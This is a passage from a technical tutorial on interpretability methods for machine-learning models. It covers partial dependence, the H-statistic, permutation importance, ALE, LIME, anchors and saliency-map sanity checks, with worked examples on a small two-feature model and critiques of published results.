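Hundreds of lines that start at different heights are hard to compare, so Goldstein and colleagues also subtract each line's value at a common starting point. In the Boston data, the lines then spread apart by up to about 14% of the price range. Colouring them by number of rooms suggested that this happens because age tends to raise the predicted price where houses have more rooms than the median and lower it where they have fewer.

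Parallel individual curves mean that the model adds the feature's effect to that of the other features. The average curve can't show this, because parallel and crossing curves can have the same average. Individual curves don't identify the other feature in an interaction, so the analyst has to guess it and colour the curves by its value.

### The H-statistic

Friedman and Bogdan Popescu proposed a number for the strength of an interaction in 2008, usually called Friedman's H-statistic. It uses the partial dependence of two features together, $PD_{jk}$, the average output when the analyst fixes both. If the two features don't interact, this surface is the sum of their separate curves. The statistic measures how far it departs from that sum:

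$$H^2_{jk} = \frac{\sum_i \big[PD_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik}) - PD_j(x_{ij}) - PD_k(x_{ik})\big]^2}{\sum_i PD_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik})^2},$$

where each function has had its mean subtracted.

The small model has only two features, so $PD_{ab}$ is the model itself. Subtracting the single-feature curves, $2a$ and 0, leaves $6ab$, whose mean square is 4. The mean square of the whole output is 16/3, so $H^2 = 4 / (16/3) = 0.75$. Three quarters of the variation is interaction, which the linear copy with an $R^2$ of 0.25 did not reproduce.

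The statistic measures the interaction's share of the pair's joint effect, not of the model's whole output. In $100c + 0.01ab$, with all three features independent and centred on 0, the pair $a$ and $b$ has the maximum $H^2$ of 1, although their interaction hardly changes any prediction. An analyst should check the size of the joint effect before paying attention to a high value.

### Permutation importance

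Breiman's scrambling of the hepatitis variables is the origin of permutation importance, which condenses a feature's role into one score. The analyst shuffles the feature's values among the records, runs the model again and measures how much its loss increases:

$$VI_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is record $i$ with a shuffled value of feature $j$.

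Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, show that if the model predicts perfectly and the loss is squared error, the score is the mean squared change in the model's output. That makes it easy to compute for the small model. Replacing $b$ with another record's value $b'$ changes the output by $6a(b' - b)$. The mean of $a^2$ is 1/3 and the mean of $(b'-b)^2$ is 2/3, so

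$$VI_b = 36 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 8.$$

Replacing $a$ changes the output by $(2+6b)(a'-a)$. The mean of $(2+6b)^2$ is 16, so $VI_a = 16 \times 2/3 \approx 10.7$.

The feature with the flat curve therefore has three quarters of the importance of the other. Shuffling it raises the predictions for some records and lowers them for others, and these changes cancel when averaged but not when squared first. The scores don't divide the output's variance between the features, though. Half of each score is the variance that remains when only the feature in question varies, which is 4 for the first and 5.33 for the second. These add up to 9.33, more than the output's total variance of 5.33, because the interaction counts in full towards both.

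A low score can also mislead when the model is imperfect. Suppose a model has learned a spurious pattern in an irrelevant feature that is independent of the others. Shuffling that feature on fresh data replaces one set of meaningless adjustments to the predictions with another, so the loss stays about the same and the feature scores about 0, even though the model uses it. Measuring the change in the model's outputs, rather than in its loss, shows whether the model uses a feature.

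### Inputs that never occur

Everything so far has assumed that the features are independent. In real data they rarely are, and partial dependence and permutation then run the model on inputs unlike any in its training data. For example, to find the average predicted price at 400 square metres, the analyst sets the area to 400 in every record, including those of one-room flats. The average then includes predicted prices for one-room flats of 400 square metres.

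As an extreme case, suppose $b$ equals $a$ in every training record. The functions $2a + 6ab$ and $2a + 6a^2$ then give the same output on all the data, so no amount of such data could favour one over the other. But the partial dependence curve for $a$ is the straight line $2a$ for the first function and the parabola $2a + 6a^2$ for the second. Each curve describes its own function correctly, and which one the analyst sees depends on how the training algorithm happened to extrapolate to the region without data.

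Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, demonstrated the problem with two features that lie close to a diagonal line. The outcome was $x_1 + x_2^2$ plus a little noise, and he trained neural networks on 50 fresh samples of 200 records. The networks predicted almost as well as the noise allowed, with a cross-validated $R^2$ of about 0.97, but many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to show the linear effect of $x_1$ and the quadratic effect of $x_2$. Good test scores don't rule out this problem, because test records come from the same narrow band as the training records.

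Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, tested permutation importance on data generated from a linear formula with ten features, so that the right ranking was known. Five features had a coefficient of 1, and another had 1.2. When all ten were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for random forests, neural networks and linear regressions. They then gave two of the five equal features a correlation of 0.9. For the forests and networks, these two now ranked above the other three, and often above the feature with the coefficient of 1.2. The ranking stayed correct for the linear regressions, because a fitted straight line extends correctly into regions without data when the true relationship is linear.

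The same paper shows the mechanism in a simpler case, where the outcome depends on $x_1$ alone and $x_2$ is only correlated with $x_1$. Near the data, the forest's predictions hardly depend on $x_2$. No training records have high $x_1$ and low $x_2$, so in that corner each tree extends a prediction from one end of the data or the other, depending on where its splits fall. The forest's prediction there therefore changes with $x_2$. Shuffling $x_2$ moves many records into that corner and the opposite one, which makes $x_2$ look important. With neural networks, predictions outside the data vary greatly from one training run to the next, which also inflates the score.

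Hooker and Mentch recommend either drawing the new values from those that are plausible given the record's other features, or training a new model after removing or shuffling the feature. Both keep the evaluation near the data, but the score then measures what a feature adds beyond the others, so a feature with a close substitute scores low. In Breiman's hepatitis data, the two variables that scored highest when scrambled were close substitutes, so removing one and retraining would probably reduce accuracy only slightly. In Hooker and Mentch's test on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important when they shuffled it in a trained forest but quite unimportant when they retrained.

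*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) reports that when features are highly correlated, importance scores computed from the trained model often differ drastically from scores computed by retraining without a feature, and that both kinds have serious shortcomings. An auditor checking how a deployed model reacts to altered inputs, including odd ones that somebody might submit, needs scores from the trained model, while a hospital deciding which test it could stop ordering needs scores from retraining.

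Borgonovo and colleagues try to generate plausible values without retraining the model. They transform each feature to follow a normal distribution, predict it from the others, shuffle only the residuals, and transform back. If the transformed features are jointly normal, the shuffled records provably follow the same distribution as the originals. This guarantee doesn't extend to data with more complicated dependence.

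### Accumulated local effects

A curve can avoid impossible houses by averaging only over real ones, so that its value at 400 square metres is the mean predicted price of houses of about that size. But such a curve mixes the effects of correlated features. Large houses also have more rooms, so the curve rises with size even if the model uses only the number of rooms. In Apley's diagonal data, the conditional averages for $x_1$ and $x_2$ were almost the same curve, each combining both effects.

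Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), averages small differences in the model's output instead of the outputs themselves. He and Jingyu Zhu published the journal version in 2020. When the feature is the size of a house, ALE works as follows.

1. Divide the range of sizes into intervals with about equal numbers of houses, such as 80 to 90 square metres.
2. For each house in an interval, compute the predicted price at the upper edge minus the predicted price at the lower edge, keeping the house's own number of rooms and other features.
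3. Average these differences within the interval.
4. Add up the averages from the smallest size to the size of interest.
5. Subtract a constant so that the curve has a mean of 0.

With interval edges $z_0, z_1, \ldots$ and $n_k$ records in interval $k$, the estimate is

$$ALE_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\, x_{ij} \in (z_{k-1}, z_k]} \big[f(z_k, x_{i,-j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,-j})\big] - c,$$

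where $k(x)$ is the interval that contains $x$.

Each difference compares the same house at two sizes, so anything the model adds for the rooms cancels out. The size changes only within its interval, so the method never needs a prediction for a one-room house of 400 square metres. In all 50 of Apley's neural networks, the ALE curves stayed close to the true line and parabola. ALE also takes less computation, because it needs two runs of the model per record, while partial dependence on a grid of 50 values needs 50.

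ALE can still extrapolate, because an interval's edge can lie slightly outside the values that occur with a record's other features. For this reason, Borgonovo and colleagues count ALE among the methods that extrapolate. Narrower intervals reduce the problem but contain fewer records, which makes the curve noisier.

Interactions remain hidden as well. With $a$ and $b$ independent, the ALE curves of the small model are $2a$ and a flat line, the same as before. With correlated features the curves become harder to interpret. Suppose $b$ is a copy of $a$ in half of the records and an independent draw in the other half, which gives a correlation of 0.5. Leaving out constants, the three kinds of curve are now:

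| Curve | For $a$ | For $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | $2a$ | 0 |
| Average over records with that value | $2a + 3a^2$ | $b + 3b^2$ |
| ALE | $2a + 1.5a^2$ | $1.5b^2$ |

The conditional average curve for $b$ includes a slope that is due to $a$, and ALE removes it. But the ALE curve for $b$ is a parabola, even though the model's output is a straight line in $b$ for every record, because each interval averages over different records. When $b$ is high, $a$ tends to be high too, and raising $b$ raises the output, whereas raising $b$ when it is low tends to lower the output. The parabola therefore doesn't show how the output for any one record would change with $b$.

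Apley considers a similar case, the product of two correlated normal features, for which partial dependence is flat and ALE is a parabola. He thinks that when an interaction is this strong, analysts shouldn't interpret the single-feature curves on their own and should plot the two features together. He doesn't claim that his ALE curve is the better one in this case.

### Adding the curves back together

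One way to judge a set of curves is to try to rebuild the model from them by adding each feature's effect, as read from its curve, to the average output. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove that when the features are independent, no sum of one-feature functions comes closer to the model in mean squared error than the sum of its partial dependence curves.

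The proof splits the model into its average, one function per feature, and interaction terms that average to 0 whenever any single feature is held fixed. If the features are independent, the one-feature functions are the centred partial dependence curves. An interaction term is uncorrelated with every function of a single feature, so no one-feature curve can capture any of it. In the small model, $6ab$ averages to 0 at every value of $a$ and at every value of $b$. No pair of one-feature curves, straight or curved, can therefore exceed an $R^2$ of 0.25, and the variance they leave unexplained is due to the interaction.

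When features are dependent, the first step of the proof fails because the average output among records with a given value of a feature is no longer the partial dependence at that value. Interaction terms can also correlate with single features. In the half-copied data above, $ab$ tends to be large when $a^2$ is large, so a curve in $a$ can predict part of $ab$. The best sum of one-feature functions is $2a + 2a^2 + 2b^2$ plus a constant, with an $R^2$ of 0.40. The sum of the ALE curves has an $R^2$ of 0.39, while the sum of the partial dependence curves has an $R^2$ of only 0.22.

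This example favours ALE because the interaction is strong and the formula is known everywhere. On 13 real datasets, Selbæk and Hammer found no reliable difference between the two methods. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, its partial dependence curves recover each function up to a constant, however correlated the features are. The sum of the curves stops being optimal only when dependence and interaction occur together, but a flexible model can learn spurious interactions in regions without data.

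The theorem also provides an easily computed warning sign. If the curves already form the best sum, multiplying each by a fitted coefficient can't improve it. When Selbæk and Hammer tried this on simulated data with independent features, the refitting changed the $R^2$ of most kinds of model by less than half a percent. At a correlation of 0.85, it improved the sum for neural networks by 59%, but for random forests by only 4%. They suspect, but haven't tested, that smooth models such as neural networks produce more extreme values outside the data, which stretches their curves. A large gain therefore suggests that the curves are unreliable, but a small gain from a random forest isn't strong evidence that the features are independent.

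### Separate curves for separate regions

If an average curve hides opposite effects, the analyst can split the records into groups with similar effects and draw a curve for each group. Earlier methods such as REPID and GADGET do this with a decision tree, and *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) generalises them. To separate interactions, its algorithm compares the individual curves with the average curve, looks for the split that most reduces the gap between them, and then repeats the search within each group.

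In one toy model, which includes the term $3x_1x_2$ with $x_2$ equal to either −1 or 1, the overall curve for $x_1$ is flat. Splitting the data on $x_2$ gives two curves, with a slope of 3 where $x_2 = 1$ and −3 where $x_2 = -1$. Each curve holds exactly for every record in its region.

For hourly bicycle rentals, the algorithm split the data by working day and by hour. The resulting curves peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. A single curve for the hour had blended these patterns together. Across three kinds of model, the gap between individual and average curves fell to 26% to 30% of its original size after one split, and to 3% or 4% after three levels of splits. The same algorithm can also search for regions where features are less dependent on each other. In those regions, partial dependence is closer to the average over real records, although 11% to 16%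 of the original gap between the two remained after three levels of splits.

The rental data suit the method because working days and days off differ abruptly. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that effects which change gradually may need many regions, and the small model has such effects. A split at $b = 0$ gives $a$ a slope of 5 in the upper half and −1 in the lower half, but the individual slopes still range from 2 to 8 in the upper half and from −4 to 2 in the lower. This split leaves a quarter of the squared gap, and each further level of halving leaves a quarter of what remained, so the gap shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. The curve for $b$ stays flat in both halves and becomes informative only after a split at $a = 0$, which gives slopes of 3 and −3.

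The feature that defines a region may also be a stand-in for a correlated one. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), which uses similar splits to build its models, warns that when a feature interacts with one of two correlated features, the algorithm may split on either. The curves can be about right in both cases, but if the algorithm picks the wrong feature, the region's label, such as "working day", names a feature that isn't part of the interaction. As with a surrogate that picks up race, the analyst can check by changing only that feature in the original model's inputs.

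### Reading a curve as cause and effect

A partial dependence curve shows cause and effect inside the model, since the analyst changes an input and the output changes as a result. The outcome in the world may not change in the same way. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* advises against using the curves for causal questions, because they show association. That advice is a sensible default, but there are exceptions.

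Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie noticed in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (2021) that Friedman's formula is the same as Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment, a standard formula for estimating the effect of an intervention from observational data. The curve therefore has a causal reading if the model is close to the true relationship between the features and the outcome, and if the other features in the model satisfy Pearl's back-door criterion. The criterion requires that the feature of interest doesn't influence any of the other features, and that together they block every path by which a common cause could link the feature of interest to the outcome.

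Lipton's flu model doesn't meet these conditions if it leaves out old age, which makes both vaccination and serious illness more likely. Adding age to the model addresses that problem, but adding every available feature can create another. Suppose a year of education directly lowers a borrower's risk of default by 2 percentage points. It also raises yearly income by $3,000, and each $1,000 lowers the risk by another half a point, so the full effect is a reduction of 3.5 points. If the model includes income, the partial dependence curve for education will show a reduction of only 2 points, because the procedure changes education but leaves everyone's income unchanged.

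The analyst can't tell from the model's outputs which features influence which, so that knowledge has to come from elsewhere, usually as a causal diagram drawn up with an expert in the field. Even with the right diagram, the curve is trustworthy only where the data contain comparable people with different values of the feature. If the data contain nobody with both a low income and a doctorate, the height of the curve at "doctorate" depends partly on extrapolating to such people.

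## Local approximation: gradients and LIME

Local approximation explains a single prediction by fitting a simple formula, usually a linear one, to the model's outputs near the input. The formula's coefficients serve as the explanation. This may be enough to explain that prediction, because a model that is complicated overall can be almost linear near one input.

### The gradient

If a model is smooth, the best linear description in a vanishingly small neighbourhood comes from its gradient, the list of its slopes with respect to each feature. For a small change $\delta$ in the input,

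$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x) \cdot \delta, \qquad \nabla f(x) = \Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \ldots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\Big).$$

In the small model $f(a,b) = 2a + 6ab$, the slope with respect to $a$ is $2 + 6b$ and the slope with respect to $b$ is $6a$. At the input $a = 0.5$, $b = -0.5$, the gradient is $(-1, 3)$, so a small increase in $b$ raises the output three times as much as the same increase in $a$ lowers it. The best linear copy of the whole model, $2a$, has a positive slope with respect to $a$, which is the wrong sign at this input.

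The approximation gets worse with distance. Changing the features by $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$ changes the output by exactly $-\Delta a + 3\Delta b + 6\,\Delta a\,\Delta b$, and the gradient omits the last term. If both features rise by 0.1, the gradient predicts an increase of 0.2 and the true increase is 0.26. If both rise by 0.5, the prediction is 1 and the true increase is 2.5.

Some models have no useful gradient. A random forest's output is constant between its thresholds, so its gradient is 0 almost everywhere, even for important features. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out a similar difficulty with confident classifiers, because a probability close to 1 hardly changes. If a classifier uses the common logistic function, its gradient is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability, so it is about 25 times smaller at 99% than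 at 50%. An analyst can avoid this by taking the gradient of the score that the classifier converts into a probability. For a forest, the only remedy is to use a neighbourhood wide enough to contain some thresholds.

### LIME step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin developed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It builds a local surrogate from the model's outputs on altered copies of the input, so it works on any model the analyst can query.

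1. Translate the input into readable features. For a text, each readable feature is a word, which is either present (1) or removed (0). For an image, it is a patch of similar neighbouring pixels, either intact or greyed out. The model itself may use quite different features, such as long lists of numbers that represent words.
2. Make altered copies by keeping a random selection of the readable features, with the number to keep also drawn at random.
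3. Run the model on each copy and record the output, such as the probability of one class.
4. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear formula to the weighted outputs, using at most $K$ readable features. The program selects them with Lasso, a regression that pushes the coefficients of less useful features to 0, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

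Write $z'$ for the on/off description of a copy $z$, $D$ for the distance and $\sigma$ for the width of the neighbourhood. The explanation of the prediction for $x$ is the readable model $g$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

For texts, the complexity penalty $\Omega(g)$ is 0 if $g$ uses at most $K$ words and infinite otherwise. The formula differs from the one for a global surrogate only in the readable features and the weights $\pi_x$, which make errors near $x$ count for more.

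Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that separated internet posts about atheism from posts about Christianity and was right on 94% of held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave large coefficients to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. But "Posting" was a strong predictor of the class in the training data, where it appeared in 22% of the posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

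They also tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees that use at most ten features for any input, so that the right features were known. On average, LIME's lists of ten features included more than 90% of the right ones. This score depends only on whether a feature appears in the list, not on the size or sign of its coefficient.

Readable features can't express everything a model might use. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". Greying out patches won't reveal the reason, because the tint covers all of them. The altered copies can also be unlike anything in the training data. An image classifier, for example, may never have been trained on photographs with grey patches.

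### How wide a neighbourhood is

The analyst chooses the width $\sigma$, and on the small model the choice can reverse the explanation. Suppose the samples come from the data, the weights treat the two features separately, and the surrogate is linear in $a$ and $b$ themselves. The features then remain independent after weighting, and the coefficient of $a$ is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_w(a,\, 2a + 6ab)}{\mathrm{Var}_w(a)} = 2 + 6m,$$

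where the subscript $w$ marks weighted quantities and $m$ is the weighted mean of $b$. In a narrow neighbourhood of $b = -0.5$, $m$ is −0.5 and the coefficient is −1, the same as the gradient. As the neighbourhood widens to take in all the data, $m$ rises to 0 and the coefficient to +2, the same as in the global copy. It changes sign where $m = -1/3$.

For example, suppose a sample has weight 1 if both of its features are within $h$ of the input's, and weight 0 otherwise.

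| $h$ | Coefficient of $a$ | Coefficient of $b$ | $R^2$ in the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | 3 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 3 | 0.77 |
| 0.83 | 0 | 2 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |

Each row gives the best linear formula for its neighbourhood, from small changes to this input in the first row to the whole population in the last. A statement that $a$ "raises the output for this case" is therefore incomplete without the width. A low $R^2$, such as 0.27, shows that no linear formula describes the neighbourhood well. But $R^2$ can't determine which width to use, because with a smooth model it is highest for the narrowest neighbourhood, even when the question is about a large change, such as a borrower doubling her savings.

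### What the default settings recover

For tables of numbers, LIME's standard software divides each feature's range into four bins with about equal numbers of training records. This changes what the coefficients mean, because each readable feature is now whether a sample falls in the same bin as the input. To make a sample, the software independently picks a random bin for each feature and draws a value inside it. The sample loses weight for every feature whose bin differs from the input's, however close the two values are.

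Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what a simplified version of this procedure recovers from a linear model. With enough samples, features the model doesn't use get a coefficient of 0, and each other coefficient is proportional to the model's slope for that feature, but the factor of proportionality varies. For the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$, which uses both features equally, LIME's coefficients were 11.4 and −4.1 at one input. Reducing the width from 1 to 0.53 made the second coefficient vanish.

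Their second analysis covers the default software. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), they show that for a linear model with slope $\lambda_j$ for feature $j$, the coefficient is

$$\beta_j = \lambda_j \big(\text{mean of } x_j \text{ in the input's bin} - \text{average of its means in the other bins}\big).$$

The width no longer matters for linear models, but the bins do. If the input lies in the middle bin of an evenly spread feature, the bracket is 0, and the feature disappears from the explanation whatever its slope. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this with a linear model of ten features. The coefficients were clearly different from 0 with four bins per feature, but all ten were close to 0 with five. The width still matters for non-linear models. In explanations of a model fitted to wine data, one coefficient changed sign as the width increased.

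The formula also shows why LIME can be insensitive to the details of a case. Inputs in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, while two nearly identical inputs on either side of a bin edge can get different ones. In the small model, let $a$ be just below 0.5 and $b$ just below −0.5, so their bins run from 0 to 0.5 and from −1 to −0.5. At the default width, the weighted mean of $b$ is about −0.07, far from the input's −0.5. This loss of locality gives $a$ an effective slope of about +1.6 instead of −1. The bracket for $a$ is 1/3, so its coefficient is about +0.5. If $a$ moves just above 0.5, the bracket becomes 1 and the coefficient triples, although the output hardly changes.

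Garreau and von Luxburg find LIME's default neighbourhood width satisfactory and advise against narrow ones, since all the coefficients shrink to 0 as the width does. But at very large widths, their formula makes each coefficient proportional to the average output over samples that share the input's bin for that feature, minus the average output over all samples. Because LIME draws the features independently, this amounts to reading a coarse partial dependence curve at one point. An explanation with a wide neighbourhood can therefore hide interactions as a partial dependence curve does, even though it is about a single case.

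The versions of LIME for text and images have no bins, and the theoretical results for them are more reassuring so far. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives the coefficients exactly and finds them meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that for smooth models, the coefficients for images resemble integrated gradients summed over each patch. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path of images.

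### Differences between runs

LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same prediction give slightly different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty, and Pastor's lecture slides, *Local surrogate interpretable model*, list it among LIME's disadvantages.

More samples reduce the sampling error. In the neighbourhood with $h = 0.5$ above, an estimate of the coefficient of $a$ typically misses the correct −1 by about 0.23 with 100 samples and by about 0.03 with 5,000, the software's default. But at $h = 0.83$, the correct coefficient is about 0, so the sign of the estimate will vary from run to run with any number of samples.

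Measurements suggest the problem is modest for ordinary tables. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, repeated LIME's explanations on eight datasets and compared the lists of coefficients by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions. The average was at least 0.98 on every dataset. This measure depends mostly on the largest coefficients, so the smaller ones may still change order. Repetition also doesn't detect a wrong neighbourhood. For example, the default settings would give $a$ a positive coefficient at the small model's input every time.

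### Rules that state where they hold

A linear explanation doesn't come with a boundary, so a reader can't tell how far from the input it remains true. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin responded in 2018 with anchors. An anchor is an if-then rule that keeps the prediction nearly fixed while the other features vary. A rule $A$ that holds for the input $x$ qualifies if

$$\Pr\big[f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } A\big] \geq \tau,$$

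with a threshold $\tau$ such as 0.95. Among the rules that qualify, the algorithm looks for one that covers as many inputs as possible.

Suppose a lender rejects an application when the small model's output is negative, as it is at $a = 0.5$, $b = -0.5$. The rule "$a > 0$ and $b < -0.3$" is an anchor for this rejection. It covers 17.5% of all inputs, and the lender would reject about 95% of those. Another applicant can check whether the rule applies to her, which she can't do with a pair of coefficients.

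The rule doesn't show how strongly each feature acts, or that a lower $a$ would bring the output closer to acceptance. For an input close to the boundary between two classes, a qualifying rule may have to be so long and specific that it covers almost no other inputs. The 95% also depends on how the algorithm samples the other features. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves some negative results on whether rules or gradients can provide much information about a very complex model.

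Pastor describes a related method, LORE, which fits a decision tree to samples near the input. It reports the branch the input follows and other branches that lead to a different class. In the lending example, the applicant could use those other branches to see what to change.

### Surrogates that can bend

Another response to LIME's poor fit is to keep the neighbourhood and replace the straight line with a more flexible function. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) builds its surrogate from hinge functions, which are 0 up to a threshold and follow a straight line beyond it, and from products of hinge functions. The method also draws all its samples from a ball around the input, whereas LIME samples from the whole range of the features and gives distant samples little weight. This sampling comes from an earlier method, LEMON, whose surrogate is linear.

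The comparison of the three methods covered five datasets, three kinds of black box and six widths. On average, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and the hinge surrogate's was 65% lower, so better sampling alone achieved most of the improvement. The hinge functions reduced LEMON's error by a further 32%.

The comparison with LIME looks too favourable. For a neural network trained on breast cancer data, LIME's error at the default width was 0.985, on probabilities that range from 0 to 1. Always predicting 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5, and a least-squares fit never does worse than a constant on the data it was fitted to. LIME's surrogates were probably fitted to quite different inputs from those Shrestha and colleagues used for scoring. The 32% improvement over LEMON is a better measure of what the hinge functions add, though they don't always help. In the breast cancer case,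 LEMON's error was lower, at 0.228 against 0.287 for the hinge surrogate.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use a neural decision tree, a small neural network that starts as an ordinary decision tree and replaces each yes/no split with a gradual transition. Its $R^2$ in the neighbourhood was higher than linear LIME's on seven of the eight datasets, with the largest gain on California house prices (0.96 compared with 0.30). On house prices in Ames, Iowa, its $R^2$ was lower (0.71 compared with 0.87). Its explanations also varied more between runs, with a similarity of 0.82 on images of digits, compared with 0.98 for linear LIME. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation increases the chance of finding an especially faithful explanation, but a user would still have to work out which one that is.

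Both papers claim that their surrogates remain readable, and neither tested it on people. There are reasons for doubt. An input follows one branch of an ordinary tree, but gradual splits send it partly down every branch, so there is no longer a single rule to read. Hinge functions can mislead even when they fit perfectly. For the small model, with $a$ between 0 and 1 and $b$ between −1 and 0, one exact surrogate is

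$$-4a + 6a(b+1).$$

Shrestha and colleagues turn such a formula into scores by adding up the coefficients for each feature or combination of features. The scores would be −4 for $a$, 6 for the combination and 0 for $b$ alone. To find that the slope with respect to $a$ is −1 at this input, a reader would have to substitute $b = -0.5$ and do the arithmetic, which is the kind of work LIME was meant to spare them.

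### Huskies and wolves

In the best-known test of whether LIME helps people, from the original paper, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, all the wolves were in snow and none of the huskies were. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

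Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning then looked at ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students wrote down whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the most influential patches, and answered the questions again. Three evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

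| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The highlighted patches are the obvious explanation for the large increase from 12 to 25, but a second look at the photographs may account for part of it, because no control group looked twice without explanations. The fall in trust is harder to interpret because every student saw a faulty classifier. The results would be the same if explanations made people suspicious of any model. A second group with a good classifier would have shown whether explanations also reduced trust in a model that worked.

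The experimenters also planted the fault, and LIME could display it because snow occupies a definite part of a picture. The result is good evidence that LIME can draw attention to this kind of fault, but it doesn't show how often users would find a fault that nobody had planted, or one with no specific location in the picture, such as the sepia tint.

In another experiment in the same paper, workers recruited online tried to pick the better of two versions of the atheism classifier. The original was right on 94.0% of held-out posts but only 57.3% of pages from other websites. The second, trained after many misleading words were removed, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. The workers saw explanations of predictions for a few documents and chose the version they expected to do better in the real world, with 100 people for each kind of explanation. They were good at picking the second version, even though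 it scored lower on held-out posts. They did better with LIME than with a simpler method that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes. The simpler method also worked well, so much of the benefit may come from seeing any reasonable list of influential words.

### Saliency maps and random weights

For an image classifier, the gradient contains a slope for every pixel. The simplest saliency map shows the size of each slope as brightness. Günther and colleagues note that such maps are often speckled and hard to interpret for ordinary networks. Networks that resist small deliberate changes to their inputs tend to have clearer maps. Researchers have also modified the calculation to get clearer maps. SmoothGrad averages the gradients for many noisy copies of the image, which in effect widens the neighbourhood. Guided backpropagation works backwards from the output to the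 pixels and discards negative signals at each layer, which produces sharp outlines of objects.

A sharp outline can be misleading, because an edge detector will draw one without using the classifier at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) therefore proposed destroying what a network has learned and checking whether its maps change. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones in the whole network at once, then layer by layer starting from the output, and in single layers with the others left intact. In the other, they compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on random labels, as in Leblanc's example of the handwritten zero.

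Replacing the small model's coefficients 2 and 6 with 1 and −3 changes its gradient at the usual input, $(0.5, -0.5)$, from $(-1, 3)$ to $(2.5, -1.5)$. A "view" that only displayed the input would be the same for every model, so it could not explain any of them.

In the tests, some popular methods produced maps that did not depend on the network's weights, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). It names guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with a coarse map of relevant regions. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods tested fully passed. It also notes that numerical comparisons sometimes distinguished the maps before and after randomisation when they looked very similar to the eye. Whether a method passes can therefore depend on how similarity is measured.

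Later work questioned whether the failures were all due to the methods. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond to that object, because there is nothing else to respond to. Their maps would then look alike even if the method reflected each network correctly. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested this with images of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from the maps of a random network. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed, so the paper found no reason in these tests to prefer either.

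This weakens the case against guided backpropagation but doesn't fully restore confidence in it. Its maps can show which of two objects a network uses, but on images of a single object, such as a medical scan with one visible organ, they may still look convincing when the network has learned nothing.

Researchers still use the randomisation test to support new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised its network layer by layer, found low similarity between the maps before and after, and concluded that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test does not establish this, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. Similarly, LIME's coefficients for the small model depend on that model's formula but have the wrong sign for $a$. To check the highlighted pixels, researchers need images like those with two objects, where they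 know in advance which part determines the label.

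## Attributions that add up to the prediction: Shapley values and integrated gradients

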